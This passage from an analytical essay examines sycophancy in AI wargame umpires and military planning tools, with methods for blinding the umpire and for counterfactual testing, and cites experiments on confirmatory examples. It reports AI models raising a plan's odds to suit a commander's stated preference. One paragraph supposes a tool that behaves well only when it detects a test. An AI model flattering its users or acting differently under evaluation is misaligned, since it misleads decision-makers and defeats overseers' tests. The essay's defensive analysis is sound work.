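The staff needs fewer pairs if the umpire outputs its odds, because a change from 80 to 85 percent then counts even when the die roll gives the same result. If the difference in odds between two rulings on the same move has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting a five-point shift would take 7.85 × (20 ÷ 5)², or about 126 pairs.

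These formulas treat every pair as separate evidence, but rulings from one game are not independent. They share a river, an enemy and a scenario, and an umpire that reads its earlier rulings can let one early remark influence its rulings for the rest of the game. The staff learns little more from five rulings that rest on that remark than from one.

The usual correction multiplies the number of pairs by

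1 + (rulings per game − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how similar the preference's effects are within a game. Epstein's games had 42 rulings each, so with a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 41 × 0.05, or about 3. The staff would then need roughly 1,430 pairs instead of 470, which means 34 games. For the same reason, Epstein calculated his margins of error by resampling whole games. These margins were wider than those based on single rulings, but he warns that they are probably still too narrow because he had only nine games.

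Repeating a few moves many times supports a narrower conclusion. Plans A and B have nine steps in total, so ruling on each step 52 times in both versions would give about 470 pairs. The brigade would learn a good deal about how the preference affects those nine rulings, which may be all it needs this week. A headquarters choosing a tool for many brigades would need to test different rivers, enemies and plans, and should look at the results for each one separately, because Popov's averages hid large effects in opposite directions.

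### Objections to blinding and testing

The most common worry about blinding is that the umpire will lose context it needs. A careless key holder might delete the commander's observations along with the preference, so the staff should include those observations in the prompt as plain facts. If the key holder is unsure whether a sentence is a fact or a preference, the staff can run the umpire with and without it and report both results. The tool that writes and improves the plans can keep the commander's full guidance because it works in a different session.

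It is fair to object that the full test takes too many resources, but that objection is weak against blinding. Popov paid about $36 for 10,944 ratings, or a third of a cent each. A wargame ruling needs a much longer prompt and a written explanation. Even if each ruling cost a hundred times as much as a rating, testing five versions of 1,430 moves would cost roughly $2,400. Secure military networks may have less computing power to spare, and officers would have to prepare the cases. It makes more sense for the developer or a central headquarters to run the full test, since they can repeat it whenever the model changes. A brigade with two hours to plan can still blind the umpire by filling in two forms and opening a clean session.

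Medical researchers often skip even easy safeguards. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, reviewed 258 trials published in four leading journals in 2010. In 125 of them, some of the people involved knew which treatments patients received and the results needed an assessor, but the researchers seldom blinded the assessors. A staff under time pressure will probably do no better unless the software blinds the umpire by default.

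A tool might also behave well only when it detects a test. If it retains earlier sessions, five nearly identical prompts in a row would be easy to detect, so the staff should switch off its memory and scatter the cases among ordinary work. The staff should also present the general's preference as it would normally arrive, perhaps in a forwarded email. If the test finds no effect but the live records keep showing Plan A's odds rising after the general speaks, the staff should trust neither result until it has tested again with real staff papers. Shapira and colleagues found that models deferred about as much when only an independent grader would see the answer, which is mildly reassuring, but they did not study whether models recognize tests. Blinding avoids this problem because an umpire can't act on a preference it hasn't been shown, even if it detects a test.

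Neither blinding nor counterfactual testing removes a bias that is present when nobody states a preference. In Epstein's games, the players claimed an average 58.5 percent chance of success, while the AI umpires' average odds ranged from 67 to 77 percent without any hint about which side to favor. The rulebook gave 74 percent, so the higher odds may not have been bias. But if an umpire always overrates attacks from the rear, it will overrate Plan A in all five versions, and the measured effect of stating a preference will be zero. A general who favors such attacks will then get a favorable answer from a tool that has passed the test.

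The staff can test the umpire for bias toward the brigade by swapping the side labels, so that the enemy attacks with Plan A and the brigade defends the bridge with the enemy's forces. The umpire's odds of a successful crossing should stay the same. The swap won't reveal a bias toward attacks from the rear, because that bias would help either side. To detect it, the staff needs evidence from outside the model, such as records of past crossings or rulings on the same blinded forms by officers from another brigade.

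## What a flattering result does to the commander's judgment

A commander who likes Plan A will feel surer of it if the AI umpire also rates it highly. That added confidence is reasonable if the rating was independent of the commander's opinion, but if the rating was based on that opinion, the commander is mistaking it for further evidence.

In the earlier example, when the commander and the tool picked the same plan, it was the better one 84 percent of the time if they judged independently, but only 70 percent if the tool copied the commander. Suppose the commander will spend another night scouting the ford unless they are at least 80 percent sure of the plan. Without a tool, they are 70 percent sure and send out the scouts. With a tool that copies them, they believe the figure is 84 percent and attack without scouting. The brigade would have been better off without the tool's result, which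 added no information and led the commander to give up whatever the scouts would have found.

A slightly biased tool can still be useful. If it copies the commander in a quarter of its decisions and judges independently in the rest, the plan they agree on is the better one 79 percent of the time. The harm comes when the commander treats the tool as fully independent and so assumes the figure is 84 percent.

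Staff papers can also seem independent when they share a source. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarizes an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes a response. An officer then sees three consistent products that all come from one invented event. If a report is twice as likely to appear when a claim is true as when it is false, three independent reports raise the probability that the claim is true from 50 percent to 89 percent, but three copies of one report justify raising it only to 67 percent.

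### How agreement builds confidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even a perfectly logical person can fall into this trap. In their model, a person sees some evidence, settles on a hypothesis and tells it to a chatbot, which replies with an example. The person then uses Bayes' rule to revise their belief. The two kinds of chatbot differ only in where the example, d, comes from:

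Unbiased chatbot: d is drawn from p(d | true process)

Sycophantic chatbot: d is drawn from p(d | h*)

Here h* is the hypothesis the person stated. The sycophantic chatbot produces the examples one would expect if the person were right.

At the bridge, the commander might think there is a 60 percent chance that the ford is unguarded, and ask the tool for five scouting reports from past nights. Say that 80 percent of nights are quiet at an unguarded ford and 40 percent at a guarded one. Each quiet night then doubles the odds that the ford is unguarded (80 ÷ 40), and each noisy night cuts them to a third (20 ÷ 60). If the ford is in fact guarded, typical selections would have these effects:

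Reports picked at random, two quiet and three noisy: 1.5 × 2² × (⅓)³ = 0.22, or 18 percent

Reports picked to fit the commander's view, four quiet and one noisy: 1.5 × 2⁴ × ⅓ = 8, or 89 percent

All the reports are genuine, and the second set even includes a noisy night, so it looks balanced.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that sycophantic examples do not change the average belief of a large group. For example, 100 commanders might each think there is a 60 percent chance that the ford is unguarded, and 60 of them might tell the tool that it is unguarded while 40 say that it is guarded. After enough reports, about 60 would be nearly certain that it was unguarded and 40 nearly certain that it was guarded, whichever was true. The proof assumes that people state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. Real commanders would probably all state the more likely one, and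 then all 100 would become certain that the ford was unguarded.

The argument also depends on people not knowing that the chatbot is fitting its answers to their views. A logical commander who knew would ignore the reports and stay at 60 percent. In theory, that is a good reason to teach officers about sycophancy, but in practice they would seldom know how much of an answer to discount.

### The number-sequence experiment

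Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people recruited online, who each had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but it is easy to guess a narrower one, such as "numbers that go up by two".

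The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instruction about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

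People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as the ordinary chatbot's users, but most still missed it, so they were right to lose confidence. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking without any instruction about sequences, and 11.8 percent found the rule. Open flattery may therefore do less harm than a one-sided choice of examples, though some of the small gaps between the lower groups could be luck. The difference between people shown sequences that fit their guess and people shown sequences that contradicted it was not statistically significant.

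People also dropped out unevenly. About 16 percent of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If a similar share of the random-sequence group had quit and all of them would have failed, the group's success rate would fall to about 25 percent, still four times that of the ordinary chatbot group. It is harder to say how far the result applies to a headquarters. The participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work, whereas a commander has far more to lose and a staff to argue with. But a commander is also likely to be more attached to the plan than the participants were to a guess about even numbers.

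The top two rows are the most useful comparison for a staff. Random examples did about twice as well as contradiction, perhaps because the chatbot chose them without regard to what the person thought. Contradiction still did better than the chatbot's ordinary behavior. These results favor hiding the commander's preference from the tool over the common suggestion of telling it to argue against the commander's plan.

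Commanders can't be relied on to notice when an AI's analysis flatters them. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the models that gave them again. In another study, by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. If a headquarters chose its AI umpire by asking generals which model seemed most objective, it could end up choosing the most sycophantic one.

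### One successful run out of five

Choosing which examples to show can mislead a commander even when the umpire is completely fair. Plan A has a 33 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is much higher:

Plan A: 1 − 0.67⁵ = 0.86, or 86 percent

Plan B: 1 − 0.59⁵ = 0.93, or 93 percent

The staff will therefore nearly always have a successful run of either plan to put in a briefing. With one run each, Plan A looks better 19 percent of the time and Plan B 28 percent. If the staff runs Plan A five times and shows the best result, but runs Plan B only once, those figures become 51 and 6 percent.

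A staff can produce a flattering result without dishonesty. Suppose the first run of Plan A fails because the umpire misread the map, and the second because somebody entered the wrong number of boats. The staff fixes both mistakes, the third run succeeds, and that run goes on the slide. A staff that reruns Plan A until it succeeds will need only about three runs on average.

More runs don't remove the problem if the staff can still choose among them. Suppose an officer words the question five ways and runs Plan A 100 times with each. Even if the wording makes no difference, the best of the five batches will typically show a success rate of about 38 percent.

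The remedy is to set the number of runs in advance and report all of them. The staff should also write down, before the first run, the version of each plan, the prompt, and the faults that would void a run, such as a software crash. If the planners change Plan A, they start a new count for the new version and keep the old results. The commander then hears that Plan A succeeded in 7 of 20 runs. The briefing can still include a successful run to show how the plan is supposed to work, as long as the slide gives the count.

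An honest count may not settle the choice. The staff would need about 540 runs of each plan to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between 33 and 41 percent. Software can do that many overnight, but officers around a map can't, so they should tell the commander that a handful of games is too few to show which plan is better.

### Training users and changing the tool

In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) argues that sycophantic AI would aggravate users' existing biases in the short term and lead the whole military organization to trust the tool too much in the long term. Kwik thinks developers can never fully solve the problem through design, so militaries must also train users and prepare procedures for when the tool flatters them anyway. The argument is theoretical, but the short-term claim fits what happened to confidence in the number-sequence experiment.

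Chinese researchers have made similar points about ordinary chatbots. In 大河网's *如何避免AI大模型“顺着你说”？* (2026), a news report about models that go along with their users, Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences says that methods based on human feedback can reduce sycophancy but may not eliminate it. Another specialist, Tian Tian, advises users to ask neutral questions that don't assume an answer. This is easy to teach, but if the prompt also includes the general's emails, they could still reveal which plan the general prefers.

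CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has examined decision-support software for commanders more broadly. It warns that language models can mislead by "increasing user acceptance of erroneous recommendations", and that the software may affect users' existing biases, especially under stress. It recommends training operators, certifying units regularly and appointing an officer in each unit to record the system's errors. That officer would be a natural choice to keep the count of runs.

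Another CSET brief on how AI failures could cause escalation recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on. A general who says "I like it" about a river crossing, then sees the system raise its estimated odds of success, will probably remember that longer than a lecture. But somebody else should choose the test cases and decide what counts as a pass, or the test may favor the general too.

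Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* describes a June 2026 article in PLA Daily, China's military newspaper, that lists operational wargaming among the activities at risk. The article warns that sycophantic AI could validate decisions already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. According to AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, it also says that people may check the output less, and calls for planning tools to show their main assumptions, the evidence against them and alternative scenarios. Other proposals include "anti-flattery" training for models, checks by several models and wargames against a real opponent.

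Another PLA Daily commentary, reported by the South China Morning Post, calls the rapid transformation of AI for combat "inevitable", so the newspaper is not asking the military to slow down. Its warning may matter especially for China, which last fought a major war in 1979. Chinese officers have few recent battles of their own to check a flattering result against. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, says China has turned to AI wargames and planning software as a substitute for combat experience.

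### The case for the tools

A supporter of these tools could reply that the realistic alternative, a human staff, also flatters the commander. Ugaki may have protected the Midway plan without any software, and staffs wrote throwaway plans long before chatbots existed. In military trials, AI tools have also produced plans and played turns much faster than people. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, see a further benefit in condensing field reports as they move up the chain of command, so that a commander gets what matters in time to use it.

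The case for using AI to write and organize plans is strong. A brigade with two hours to plan might otherwise develop only one plan, and even a rough second one gives the commander something to compare it with. The staff could also use the time saved for a blinded umpire or a better red cell.

Producing more options doesn't ensure that anyone examines them. In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), Srivatsan, a retired Indian officer, argues that AI can readily generate unlikely scenarios and that the failure comes in deciding which ones get priority. Srivatsan also thinks sycophancy "amplifies commander bias rather than challenging it". If a tool writes 40 plans but displays only the three that best suit the commander's known tastes, the commander may feel as though all 40 had competed.

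A tool that flatters commanders less than their staffs do could still mislead them more if they trust it more. Most generals know that their colonels want to please them and can allow for it. They may not make the same allowance for software if they assume, as the participants in Cheng's study tended to, that it has no stake in the answer.

### When a human makes the final decision

Military officials often answer worries about AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* counted the PLA Daily articles that explicitly say so, which rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper's coverage of AI grew almost as fast, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the reassurance has become only slightly more common per article about AI.

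Human control protects against some errors. At the Army's staff college, officers corrected loss estimates that were too favorable to their own side. But this protection depends on the person having an independent reason to doubt the result, and a flattering result removes the most obvious one. The participants in the number-sequence experiment also made every final decision themselves, yet 94 percent of those with the ordinary chatbot gave the wrong rule.

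Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, makes this worse when it combines with a preference. Commanders, like Rubel's students, are more likely to question an unwelcome result than a welcome one. Suppose a fair tool makes ten errors that help Plan A and ten that hurt it. If the staff fixes eight of the unwelcome errors but only two of the welcome ones, eight errors in Plan A's favor remain and two against it, so the human review has added a bias that the tool didn't have.

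The tool also shapes the decision before the commander makes it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, call AI systems "epistemic actors". According to Small Wars Journal's summary, they mean that the systems determine which data count as valuable and present commanders with "actionable options". Even a commander who is free to reject every option can't easily ask about one the system left out.

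There is still little evidence on how officers behave when using planning tools. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, worry about "cognitive offloading", in which people leave their thinking to AI, but the research they cite comes largely from education. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that militaries should focus less on the model's reliability alone and more on how well people and machines work together. A staff college could test the effect on officers' judgment by giving one group a blinded umpire and another an umpire that had seen their preferences, then comparing how often each group chose the better plan and how sure they were. A third group with no umpire would show whether either umpire helped.

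### US policy

The best-known American rule on human control, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. A program that only ranks plans or umpires a wargame is not a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it, even though its output may help a commander decide where a brigade attacks.

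Recent policy has focused on getting AI into use. Annett and Giordano write that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wants rapid adoption across the whole department. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised AI's "boundless opportunities to increase efficiency" when the department launched GenAI.mil. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所.

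The month before, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their most advanced AI on classified networks. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) says the agreements allow "lawful operational use" and are meant to "augment warfighter decision-making", with several suppliers so that the department doesn't depend on one. These terms don't rule out an AI umpire that raises a plan's odds because the commander likes it. Using such an umpire would probably be lawful, and a second supplier's model might favor the same plan.

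A short rule aimed at this problem could require the supplier to report how much a commander's stated preference changes the rulings of each version of its AI umpire, and require the staff to report every run. A headquarters could put the first requirement in its next contract and adopt the second as standing procedure, without waiting for a new directive.
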